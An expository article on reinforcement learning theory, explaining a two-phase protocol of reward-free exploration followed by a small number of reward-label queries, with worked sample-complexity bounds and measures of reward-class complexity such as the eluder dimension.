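# Reward-free exploration followed by few reward queries in reinforcement learning

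## Environment steps, reward labels and the two-phase protocol

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, which scores that action, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game, the reward can come from the score the game already keeps. Many other tasks have no score, so a person, a laboratory test or some other expensive source has to supply the reward.

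One way to reduce the number of labels the judge must give is to split the work into two phases. The agent first explores the environment without any reward and records what happens. The judge then labels a small, carefully chosen part of the record, and a computer uses the record and the labels to work out a good way to act. Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions the number of labels does not depend on how long the agent explored or how close to perfect its final behaviour has to be.

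### States, policies and values

A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do in it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the example of a robot, for which the state might be the current sensor readings and the action a motor command. The action takes the environment to a new state, and this change is called a transition. Transitions are usually random, and each state-action pair has its own probability distribution over next states. The agent does not know these distributions at the start and can only estimate them by trying actions and observing what follows. Theorists call this a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

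An episode is one run of the agent through the environment. It lasts H steps, after which the environment resets, and H is the horizon. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, possibly a different one at different steps of the episode. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

V(π) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ]

Here s₁ and a₁ are the state and action at the first step, r₁ is the reward function for that step, and E averages over the randomness of the transitions. A policy π is ε-optimal when V⋆ − V(π) ≤ ε, where V⋆ is the highest value any policy can reach. For instance, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the horizon is 10, values lie between 0 and 10, so a 0.1-optimal policy falls short of the best by at most 1% of that range.

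An unlucky run of exploration can mislead any algorithm, so guarantees allow for a small probability of failure, δ. They take the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy after N episodes". The number of episodes needed for such a guarantee is the sample complexity. Bounds on it are usually written in O-tilde notation, where Õ(g) means at most a constant times g, ignoring factors that are powers of logarithms. This notation can hide a factor of log(1/ε), which grows slowly as ε shrinks, so a quantity described as constant may still depend on ε. Kong and Yang's full expression for the number of labels has no log(1/ε) term.

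### Two budgets

For an environment with S states and A actions, Steier gives the sample complexity of ordinary reinforcement learning as about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted shortfall ε therefore requires four times as many episodes.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard reinforcement learning loop, in which the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. K episodes of H steps therefore require K × H rewards. This is not a problem when a program computes the rewards, but if a person has to judge each step, quadrupling the number of steps also quadruples the person's work.

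Reward labels can take far more time and money to obtain than environment steps. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. A generative model can list billions of candidate molecules on a computer, but confirming that a single one can be made, binds to its target and is not toxic takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. It therefore makes sense to count episodes and reward queries separately. A reward query is a request to the judge for one label, and the query complexity is the number of queries needed for a stated guarantee.

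Nothing in the problem itself requires the number of reward labels to depend on the number of environment steps. The agent learns how the environment responds to its actions by taking steps in it, and learns which actions are good from the labels.

Suppose a robot arm that puts cups on a rack makes 10 moves per episode and runs 400 episodes overnight, recording 4,000 moves. A person who spends ten seconds judging each move needs about eleven hours. Getting the arm twice as close to optimal takes 1,600 episodes, which would take about forty-four hours to judge. But the person's judgment may depend only on how hard the arm grips, how far it tilts the cup, and whether it is over the edge of the table. Fifty well-chosen moves, which take about eight minutes to judge, might be enough to learn that rule. The rule can then be used to label all the other moves, whether there are 4,000 or 16,000 in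 total. The arm still needs thousands of moves to learn how cups slip and how its imprecise joints behave.

These figures are only illustrative, but similar gaps do occur. In a small simulation by Kong and Yang, finding a 0.01-optimal policy took about 2,000 environment steps and about 150 queries. They also cite 2021 experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which agents learned complex tasks from roughly a million steps and 100 to 1,000 queries.

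### The protocol

The procedure has five steps, of which the first makes up the exploration phase and the other four the labelling and planning phase.

1. The agent runs K episodes without seeing a reward. It records the state and action at every step, and so also which state followed.
2. An algorithm picks a small number of state-action pairs from the record.
3. The judge labels each of these pairs. In Kong and Yang's version the label is "good" or "bad", and the judge sometimes gets it wrong.
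4. The algorithm fits a reward function to the labels. This function assigns a reward to every pair, including those that the judge never saw.
5. A planner estimates the transition probabilities from the record and computes a policy that does well under the fitted reward. The agent does not go back to the environment.

Jin and colleagues, who introduced the first phase in its modern form, had a different use in mind. Engineers often adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and with an ordinary algorithm every adjustment means exploring again. In their setting, the agent is given a complete reward function after exploration ends and doesn't have to query for it. They remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle, because an agent that has visited every important state-action pair often enough has also seen many rewards. This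 is true if every visit reveals a reward without a separate query. Kong and Yang study the case where visits are easy to collect but rewards are not, so the agent must query for reward labels one at a time. The difficulty of obtaining feedback has since become one of the standard reasons for separating the phases. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) lists it alongside rewards that are designed after the data are collected and tasks that share one environment. The last reason also applies to Kong and Yang's setting, because for a second task in the same environment the agent can reuse its exploration data and needs only new labels.

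Step 5 makes the protocol demanding because the agent cannot go back for more data. It must record enough evidence about every state a good policy might reach before it has any information about which policies are good.

### Choosing from a pool, and getting a pool to choose from

Steps 2 to 4 come from pool-based active learning, an older field in which a learner starts with a large collection of unlabelled examples, the pool, and picks which ones to have labelled. A passive learner has to take labelled examples as they come. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) uses a textbook case to show how picking can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose n points lie on a line, with one label for all points below an unknown cut-off and another for all points above it. The learner queries the two end points. If their labels match, every point between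 them has the same label. If they differ, the learner queries the middle point, keeps the half whose end points have different labels, and repeats. This finds all n labels in at most log₂ n + 2 queries.

If the reward depended only on how hard the arm grips the cups, 14 labels would be enough to determine the rewards for 4,000 recorded moves, and 16 would be enough for 16,000. Zhu (2023) makes the same comparison in terms of accuracy in *Interactive Machine Learning*. To reduce its error rate to one in a thousand, a passive learner needs on the order of a thousand labels, while an active learner needs on the order of ten.

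Savings like these don't always hold. Kane and colleagues point out that when the points lie in a plane and an arbitrary straight line separates the two labels, active learning needs as many labels as passive learning in the worst case. According to Zhu, exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple classes of rules and under favourable assumptions about the judge's errors. Even for points on a line, the count rises from 14 to 16 as the pool grows. A constant label count is therefore a stronger claim than the usual one for active learning, and it will need assumptions about the reward and the judge.

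Another, more basic obstacle to using active learning here is that it assumes a pool of unlabeled examples. Someone classifying photographs can usually start with a collection of them, but the robot arm starts with only its initial position and can record only the situations it reaches. Suppose the most informative moves are those on a nearly full rack, which the arm reaches only after nine correct moves in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. Random motion gets there about once in 4⁹ (262,144) episodes. More generally, Jin and colleagues point out that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach the part of an environment where the reward is.

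According to Kong and Yang, active learning does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning because the state-action pairs that matter most for learning the reward may be hard for the agent to reach. The judge might be able to label such a pair from a description, but this would help little because the planner would still have no data on how to reach it or what happens next. Exploration therefore has to be deliberate, since it must supply both the pool from which queries are drawn and the transition data for the planner.

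### Paying for rewards while exploring

An agent can instead explore and query rewards at the same time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent decides at each step which action to take and whether to incur a penalty to see the reward. It tries to maximise its total reward minus its total penalties. It can query only the current state-action pair, so if it later needs a label for an earlier pair, it has to return to that pair.

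When fees and rewards are combined into one sum, the best number of labels depends on the fee and on how long the agent will keep acting, since an early label helps over all the remaining steps. Other schemes tie the number of labels directly to the amount of experience. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a paper on training language models, caps labels at a set share of all training samples, so twice as many rounds of the same size allow twice as many labels.

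Krueger and colleagues give an argument for exploring first. The agent can learn the transitions without querying any rewards, and in some environments it does best to learn them before its first query. One of their test environments is a long corridor with a fork at the end. Every policy passes through the corridor, so a reward label there cannot change any decision, and only the states beyond the fork are worth querying. An agent that has already learned the transitions can work this out before it makes any queries.

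The two-phase protocol requires that order. The agent explores without labels, so it spends episodes in regions that the judge would have dismissed at once. This makes the protocol a good choice for a simulator or a sturdy robot but a bad one for a clinical trial, another of Krueger and colleagues' examples of expensive rewards, because every episode there involves a patient.

### When can the label count stay fixed?

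In a small environment, the number of labels can stay the same while the number of episodes grows. The judge can label every state-action pair once for each step of the episode, or several times if the judge is fallible, and after that further episodes produce nothing new to label. This takes at least S × A × H labels, a number that does not depend on ε but does depend on the size of the environment. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for anyone to label them all, so the interesting case is one in which the number of labels depends on neither ε nor the size of the environment.

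The number of reward queries may not need to grow as ε shrinks, because each label is a verdict of "good" or "bad". Once the fitted reward function gives the right verdict wherever it matters, more labels cannot reduce the error. Transition probabilities, however, can only be approximated, so a smaller ε requires more data. Kong and Yang's bound of Õ(H · dim² / Δ²) queries relies on this difference. Here dim measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and Δ measures the reliability of the judge. The bound is hard to prove because the exploration data grows as ε shrinks, and the same few labels must determine the verdicts for all of it.

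## Exploring an environment without rewards

How much exploration data the agent needs depends on how freely someone can choose the reward afterwards, and theorists distinguish two settings.

In reward-free exploration, the data must work for every possible reward function at once. Let r be a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and let π_r be the policy that the planner computes for r from the exploration data. The guarantee is:

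P( V⋆(r) − V(π_r; r) ≤ ε for every r ) ≥ 1 − δ

Because "for every r" is inside the probability, the policy must be ε-optimal even if someone inspects the finished data and picks a reward that makes the region with the least data matter.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term reward-agnostic exploration for an easier setting. The agent explores without using rewards, and the planner must then return an ε-optimal policy for each reward function on a list. The list does not depend on the exploration data, so no reward can be chosen to exploit gaps in the data. Its length is at most polynomial in S, A and H, and the number of episodes grows only logarithmically with that length.

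The difference between the reward-free and reward-agnostic guarantees matters when the reward is learned from labels. A reward function fitted to labels on recorded pairs depends on which pairs the agent recorded, so it is not independent of the data. The reward-free guarantee covers such a function without further conditions, but the reward-agnostic guarantee covers it only if it is certain to be on a list fixed before exploration.

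### Why good transition estimates are enough

From the record, the planner can estimate each transition probability P_h(s′|s, a) as the share of visits to (s, a) at step h that led to s′. These estimates, written P̂, define a simulated environment. Let V̂(π) be the value of a policy there and V(π) its value in the real environment, both under the same reward. The value-difference lemma, also known as the simulation lemma, gives the gap exactly:

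V̂(π) − V(π) = E_π[ Σ_h Σ_s′ ( P̂_h(s′|s_h, a_h) − P_h(s′|s_h, a_h) ) · V̂_{h+1}(s′) ]

Here V̂_{h+1}(s′) is the reward that π would still collect in the simulated environment from s′ onwards, and E_π averages over runs of π in the real one. If π runs in the real environment up to some step and in the simulated one from there on, moving the switch one step earlier changes the value only through the transition at that step. Adding up these changes over all H steps gives the formula.

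An error in P̂ therefore affects a policy's value in proportion to how often the policy visits the state-action pair where it occurs. Suppose P̂ puts 10% of the probability for some pair on the wrong next states, but no policy visits that pair more than once in 10,000 episodes. With a horizon of 10, the error changes the value of any policy by at most 10 × 0.1 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

Jin and colleagues use this to ignore states that are too hard to reach. They call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least ε/(2SH²). Each other state adds an error of at most H × ε/(2SH²), and there are at most S of them at each of the H steps, so together they add at most ε/2. The agent needs good data only on the significant states, in proportion to how often a policy can reach them.

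Now suppose that V̂(π) is within ε/2 of V(π) for every policy, and the planner returns the policy π̂ that is best in the simulated environment. Then, writing π⋆ for the policy that is truly best:

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε/2 ≥ V̂(π⋆) − ε/2 ≥ V(π⋆) − ε

So π̂ is ε-optimal. If the estimates are accurate in this sense for every reward function, the same data serve all of them.

Covering every reward function requires more samples. For a single fixed function V of the next state, n visits to a state-action pair estimate its average to within about H/√n. An arbitrary reward can make any V relevant, and the error bound that holds for all of them at once is larger, about H·√(S/n). Matching the accuracy for a single V therefore takes S times as many visits.

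### Seeking out each state in turn

Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns to reach every state separately.

1. For each state s and step h, it makes up a reward that pays 1 if the agent is in s at step h and nothing otherwise. The value of a policy is then simply its probability of being in s at that step.
2. It runs an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, EULER, on this made-up reward for a set number of episodes, and keeps all the policies that EULER tried.
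3. In each of these policies it replaces the choice of action in s at step h with a random one, so that the agent tries every action there.
4. It pools the policies for all S × H targets. This pool is the policy cover. The agent then collects its actual data by playing policies drawn at random from the cover.

The made-up rewards cost nothing, because the agent can compute them from the states it observes and needs no judge.

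For every significant state, each state-action pair appears in the resulting data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the best policy for reaching that pair. The factor of 2 is there because EULER's policies may reach the state only half as often, on average, as the best policy does. The A comes from choosing the action at random, and the SH from having SH groups of policies, only one of which targets this state and step. EULER suits the task because its shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks as that value does, so it still works for states that even the best policy rarely reaches.

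With this coverage, on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes of data are enough. Building the cover takes another S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes, since EULER has to start from scratch for each target. Theorists often leave out this second term because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it can be much larger than the first at realistic values of ε.

### Going where the estimates are worst

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, do without separate targets. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps a running upper bound on how wrong the simulated environment could be about any policy under any reward. For a pair (s, a) that the agent has visited n times at step h, the bound is:

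E_h(s, a) = min{ H − h, (H − h)·√(2β/n) + Σ_s′ P̂_h(s′|s, a) · max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) }

The term with √(1/n) is the bonus, which is large for pairs the agent has seldom tried. The factor β depends on δ and grows roughly in proportion to S. The sum adds the errors that could arise later in the episode, assuming the agent always takes the most uncertain action b. The algorithm computes E backwards from the last step, where no later errors remain.

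In each episode the agent takes the action with the largest E in every state. It stops exploring once the largest E in the starting state falls to ε/2, the accuracy the planning argument requires. The idea goes back to a 1994 algorithm by Claude-Nicolas Fiechter for finding the best policy under one given reward. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that exploring this way takes on the order of S²AH⁴/ε² episodes when ε is small.

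Another test of RF-UCRL used a chain of 31 states, where the agent starts in the middle, moves left or right, and goes the wrong way 10% of the time. An agent acting at random did not reach either end. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, and its estimate of the best achievable value was nearly as accurate as that of an agent allowed to sample any state-action pair directly. Another algorithm, which had access to a reward placed at the right-hand end, concentrated on that side and needed far fewer episodes than RF-UCRL before it could stop.

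*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) removed one factor of H by changing the bonus from 1/√n to 1/n. The error of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n, and RF-UCRL adds up these errors as if the value could vary as widely as possible at every step. But an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so the variance contributed by all the steps together is at most H². Ménard and colleagues use this limit by adding up squared errors, which shrink as 1/n, and taking a square root only once, at the start of the episode.

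The contributions to the variance depend on the reward, which the agent does not know. The proof therefore separates them from the visit counts and uses the bound H², which holds for every reward. The new bonus makes the agent move on sooner. After 100 visits to a pair, the new bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its initial size, while the old one would have fallen to a tenth.

### One run with a changing reward

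Ridel and Cohen first ask what an ideal exploration policy would look like. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that a policy visits (s, a) at step h. They consider the policy that maximises the sum of log μ_h(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so this policy cannot neglect any pair it can reach.

Call its visit probabilities μ⋆. Since they maximise the sum, shifting them slightly towards those of another policy π cannot increase it. The derivative of log μ is 1/μ, so the sum of (μ^π − μ⋆)/μ⋆ is at most zero, which rearranges to:

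Σ_{s,a,h} μ_h^π(s, a) / μ⋆_h(s, a) ≤ SAH for every policy π

This sum has SAH terms, so the ratio of how often π visits a pair to how often μ⋆ does is at most 1 on average. Jin and colleagues' cover guarantees only that each ratio is at most 2SAH.

The agent cannot solve for μ⋆ directly without knowing the transitions. Ridel and Cohen approximate it by giving the agent a made-up reward of 1/(c + N) for each pair, where N is the number of visits to the pair so far at that step and c is a constant. This reward falls as visits accumulate, much as the derivative 1/μ falls as μ grows. An online learning algorithm designed for rewards that change between episodes runs once through this sequence of rewards. The exploration policy is the average of the policies the algorithm plays, and the agent uses it to collect data for estimating the transitions.

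When the true reward arrives, the planner is pessimistic, as in Li and colleagues' method. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair, with larger penalties for pairs the agent has visited less, so that the final policy avoids poorly explored regions. Li and colleagues also aim for broad coverage, but they run a learning algorithm many times to get it and have to re-estimate the transitions each time. Using a single run reduces the number of episodes needed to find the exploration policy from S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε to S²AH⁴/ε.

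### How many episodes exploration takes

The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step and transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. The last column gives their values for a small environment with S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.2.

| Setting | Source | Episodes | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-free | Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε | 5 billion + 40 trillion |
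| Reward-free | Kaufmann and colleagues | S²AH⁴/ε² | 500 million |
| Reward-free | Ménard and colleagues | S²AH³/ε² | 50 million |
| Reward-free, lower bound | Ridel and Cohen | S²AH³/ε² | 50 million |
| Reward-agnostic | Li and colleagues | SAH³/ε² + S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε | 2.5 million + 500 trillion |
| Reward-agnostic | Ridel and Cohen | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 2.5 million + 100 million |

The lower bound means no reward-free algorithm can do better than order S²AH³/ε² in the worst case. It matches the upper bound of Ménard and colleagues, so the rate for finite environments is known up to constants and logarithmic factors.

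The proof builds on an earlier lower bound of S²AH²/ε² by Jin and colleagues. Their construction starts with a single state where each action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probability. Under one known reward, the agent would only have to estimate the average payoff of each action. If any subset of the end states could be rewarded, the agent has to learn the whole distribution, which multiplies the bound by S. Adding a tree that leads to about S such starting states multiplies the number of distributions to learn by about S. The H² factor appears because the agent remains in an end state for the rest of the episode, so a small error in where it lands repeats at every step.

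Ridel and Cohen added the last factor of H in 2026. In their version, the agent can wait at the start, and the transition probabilities change from step to step. A reward revealed after exploration can require the agent to leave at one particular step, so it has to learn a separate set of distributions for each possible departure time.

For a fixed list of rewards, the leading term SAH³/ε² is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward. When ε is small enough and the list is short, exploring without seeing the reward requires almost no extra data. Allowing every possible reward multiplies the data needed by S, which is 20 in the example.

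At ε = 0.2, however, the reward-agnostic bound saves nothing. The 2.5 million episodes are only its leading term, and Ridel and Cohen's other term adds 100 million. Ménard and colleagues' bound of 50 million is lower, and it applies here because an algorithm that works for every reward also works for a short list. Ridel and Cohen's total drops below it only when ε is under about 0.095, and the leading term becomes the larger part of their bound only when ε is below 1/(SH) = 0.005. For Li and colleagues' bound, the corresponding threshold is one billionth.

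The expressions show how the number of episodes grows as the environment gets larger or the accuracy finer, but the figures don't predict how long a real run would take. The constant in Ménard and colleagues' theorem is 5587e⁶, or about 2.25 million, and it is multiplied by a squared logarithm. The expressions also show that exploration can take far more episodes than there are rewards to label. The example has only 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of state, action and step for a judge to label, compared with tens of millions of episodes.

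Bounds in other papers can look much smaller because they use different assumptions and reward scales. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) obtain S²A/ε², with only a logarithmic dependence on H. They assume transition probabilities are the same at every step, and they scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1. An ε of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 10 is 0.02 on theirs, so their expression gives 5 million episodes in the example. The remaining factor of 10 comes from letting the transitions differ across the 10 steps.

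### Why maximising entropy can explore badly

A natural alternative is to maximise the entropy of the states that the agent visits, −Σ μ(s) log μ(s), which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. Researchers also use entropy to pre-train neural agents. Entropy resembles Ridel and Cohen's sum of logarithms, but it multiplies each logarithm by the state's probability, μ(s), so it falls only slightly if the agent stops visiting a rarely visited state altogether.

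Suppose that half of all episodes end in a hallway whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to one of ten equally likely rooms. The right door leads to an eleventh room one time in ten and otherwise back to the hallway. Taking the right door usually adds to the hallway's already large share, which lowers the entropy of the state distribution. The policy with the highest entropy therefore takes the right door about once in a billion choices and reaches the eleventh room about once in 20 billion episodes, whereas an agent that always took the right door would reach it once in 20 episodes. A policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the state probabilities takes the right door about one time in ten and reaches the eleventh room about once in 200 episodes.

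If a later reward is given only in the eleventh room, the maximum-entropy data are useless. The objective itself is at fault, since the policy in the example maximises entropy exactly.

The best-known quantitative criticism of maximum-entropy exploration is based on a calculation by Jin and colleagues. They show that a number of episodes proportional to S⁵ is sufficient for one such method, but state that they do not claim it is necessary. They also analyse the average log visit probability rather than the entropy. Their calculation therefore does not support Ridel and Cohen, who cite it as showing that maximum-entropy exploration requires that many episodes.

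### Large environments with linear structure

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot with a camera. To do better, the agent must be able to generalise from states it has visited to states it has not. The simplest assumption that allows this is a linear MDP. The agent has a known function φ that describes each state-action pair by d numbers, its features, and both the transitions and the reward are linear in them:

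P_h(s′|s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), η_h⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The agent does not know η_h or μ_h, which now stands for a list of d weights for each next state. Under this assumption the expected future reward of any policy is also linear in φ, so the agent can estimate it by linear regression. A finite environment is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature and d = SA.

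*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) explores such environments with a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of a state-action pair and Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over all pairs visited so far at that step. The bonus is large when a pair's features point in a direction that the data hardly cover, including for pairs the agent has never visited. If each pair has its own feature and has been visited n times, the square root reduces to 1/√(n + 1), close to the bonus in RF-UCRL. The algorithm divides the bonus by the episode length H and uses it as a made-up reward, so the agent plans whole episodes towards poorly covered directions. Once the real reward arrives, the planner runs the regression it used during exploration on the stored data.

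This takes on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, whatever the number of states and actions. With 10 features, H = 10 and ε = 0.2, this expression equals 25 billion. The bound is poor for small environments. In the 20-state example, d would be 100 and the expression would equal 25 trillion. The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the same features.

An algorithm that learns from rewards often needs only the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable future reward from each state-action pair. Wang and colleagues proved that under the weaker assumption that only this function is linear in the features, reward-free exploration can require an exponential number of episodes, even when every transition is deterministic. A polynomial number is enough in such a deterministic environment if the agent sees rewards while it explores. A polynomial number also suffices without rewards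 if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state-action pair.

An agent that sees rewards can fit the value function as it explores and use it to rule out parts of the environment. Without rewards, the agent has no value function to fit, and features that describe only values give it no information about where its actions lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that features for reward-free exploration may have to encode the transitions.

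Later work has improved on the rate for linear MDPs. Steier gives a sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² for a standard algorithm that sees rewards, a factor of H² below Wang and colleagues' bound. According to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), no such gap is inherent in linear MDPs. This is compatible with the extra factor of S in finite environments, because the comparison concerns the hardest linear MDPs with d features, and finite environments are a special case.

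Researchers have also extended reward-free exploration beyond known linear features, to block MDPs and low-rank MDPs. In a block MDP, each observation, such as a camera image, comes from one of a small number of hidden states. In a low-rank MDP, the transitions are linear in features that the agent has to learn. Most of these algorithms run one episode after another, which can be slow. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) shows that in finite environments, a polynomial number of agents working in parallel can learn the transitions in H rounds, where H is the horizon and the agents pool their data after each round.

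## How complex a class of reward functions is

A few labels can determine the rewards of thousands of other state-action pairs only if most reward functions are ruled out in advance, because if any function were possible, a label would give information only about its own pair. Kong and Yang therefore assume that the judge answers "good" for a state-action pair z with probability f⋆(z), where f⋆ is some function in a known set F, the reward class. The true reward is 1 if f⋆(z) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

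### When earlier values settle the next one

Suppose the judge of the robot arm responds to two things, the grip force g and the tilt t of the cup, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the response is linear, f(g, t) = w₀ + w₁g + w₂t, with three unknown weights. For now, let the judge report the value of f exactly. Three moves give:

- f(0, 0) = 0.9
- f(1, 0) = 0.7
- f(0, 1) = 0.3

So w₀ = 0.9, w₁ = −0.2 and w₂ = −0.6, and these weights determine the value of every other move. For example, a move with g = 0.5 and t = 0.25 has the value 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.65, so we can tell it is a good move without asking the judge.

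Three badly chosen moves would not have been enough. With no tilt and grips of 0, 0.5 and 1, the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The third follows from the first two, and none gives any information about tilt. In a class that is linear in d features, the values at d pairs determine all the others if the feature vectors of those pairs are linearly independent.

Russo and Van Roy extended this way of counting to arbitrary classes of functions in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They imagine a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters, but who must always tell them something that does not follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters can determine her position.

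The formal definition allows for small errors. A pair z is ε-dependent on z₁, …, zₙ if any two functions f and f′ in F that satisfy

√( Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(z) − f′(z)| ≤ ε. Otherwise z is ε-independent of them, which means that two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still differ noticeably at z. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

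Allowing errors makes the sequences longer. In the example, suppose two functions differ by a, b and c at the first three moves. They then differ by b + c − a at g = t = 1, which can be as large as √3·ε when a² + b² + c² = ε². The move at g = t = 1 is therefore ε-independent of the first three, even though the exact values at those three would determine its value.

With a single feature x between 0 and 1, and f = w·x for a weight w between 0 and 1, one exact value of f is enough to find w. But a difference in w that is too small to notice at a small x can be noticeable at a larger one. A sequence that starts just above x = ε and grows by a factor of √2 at each step can continue until x reaches 1, with each point independent of the earlier ones. The sequence has 14 points at ε = 0.01 and 27 at ε = 0.0001.

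For d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that this rate cannot be improved. The constants are not small. For three features, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, an upper bound from *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) is 167 at ε = 0.01.

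### Counting the functions that labels must tell apart

A real judge gives a noisy yes or no, so a wrong reward function can fit the labels by luck. A larger class is more likely to contain such a function. In an infinite class, most functions are nearly identical to others, so theorists count only those that differ by more than some accuracy α. The covering number N(F, α) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class F is within α of one of them at every state-action pair.

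Take a class with three weights between 0 and 1, and three non-negative features that add up to at most 1. At α = 0.01 it is enough to try 50 values for each weight, so the covering number is 50³ = 125,000. Halving α doubles the number of values per weight and multiplies the covering number by 2³ = 8. The exponent, 3, is the Kolmogorov dimension:

dim_K(F) = lim sup log N(F, α) / log(1/α) as α → 0

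The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of N, the number of candidate functions, because the chance that a given wrong function still fits the labels falls exponentially with the number of labels. Doubling N therefore requires only a fixed number of additional labels.

Kong and Yang divide the eluder dimension by log(1/α) in the same way, which removes the logarithm found in the linear case. Their measure of complexity is the larger of the two results:

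dim_E(F) = lim sup dim_E(F, α) / log(1/α) as α → 0

dim(F) = max{ dim_E(F), dim_K(F) }

This is the quantity that appears squared in their bound on the number of queries.

### Values for common classes

The table gives orders of magnitude for four classes. In a generalised linear class, f(z) = g(⟨φ(z), w⟩) for a fixed increasing function g, and r is the ratio of g's steepest slope to its shallowest.

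| Reward class | dim_E(F, ε) | dim_K(F) | dim(F) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear in d features | d·log(1/ε) | d | d |
| Generalised linear in d features | r²d·log(1/ε) | d | r²d |
| Quadratic in p features | p²·log(1/ε) | p² | p² |
| Any value for each of SA pairs | SA | SA | SA |

In the last row, every state-action pair has its own feature, so the reward of one pair can't be inferred from the others. With 20 states and 5 actions, dim(F) is about 100. The query bound scales with the square of this, 10,000, so it is worse than querying each of the 100 pairs several times.

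Kong and Yang give the order for generalised linear classes as d, which treats r as a constant. But r can be large in the logistic model, one of their two examples, where g(u) = eᵘ/(1 + eᵘ). A more decisive judge makes fewer mistakes but has a larger r, and so a worse complexity bound. If the judge's approval rate ranges from 2% for the worst moves to 98% for the best, r² is about 160. If it ranges from 0.03% to 99.97%, r² is about 695,000.

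It is unclear how much of this factor is real. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) proved that for logistic models, a version of the eluder dimension computed from prediction losses can grow exponentially with the size of the weights. However, their lower bound divides the exponent by 4,300, so it matters only when the weights and the number of features are both in the thousands. They also show that the exponential growth disappears when the dimension is computed using only functions close to the true one.

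A class can have a small eluder dimension without being linear in a small number of features. Suppose a panel has 20 switches, and the reward depends on whether the number of switches turned on in some unknown subset is even. The panel has about a million settings, but the rewards at 20 well-chosen settings determine the rewards at all the others, by the same elimination as in the linear case but with arithmetic modulo 2. Li, Foster and colleagues show that writing this class as a generalised linear model would take at least 1,023 features.

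### A single good state-action pair

Now suppose that at most one of n state-action pairs is good and the judge never errs. Each "bad" label rules out one pair and gives no information about the others. In the worst case the judge has to label every pair, and the eluder dimension is n. Russo and Van Roy used nearly the same class to show why measures from ordinary supervised learning don't work here.

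The standard measure in supervised learning is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points on which the functions in a class can produce every possible combination of labels. The single-spike class has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions labels two pairs "good". The class is easy to learn in the usual sense, because a rule that always answers "bad" is wrong on at most one pair in n and needs no labels.

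That rule is useless to an agent. If one of 4,000 recorded moves is good, the rule is right 99.975% of the time but gives the planner no reason to prefer one policy over another. Supervised learning measures average error over a fixed distribution of examples, whereas a planner looks for the pairs with the highest reward and may return to them in every episode.

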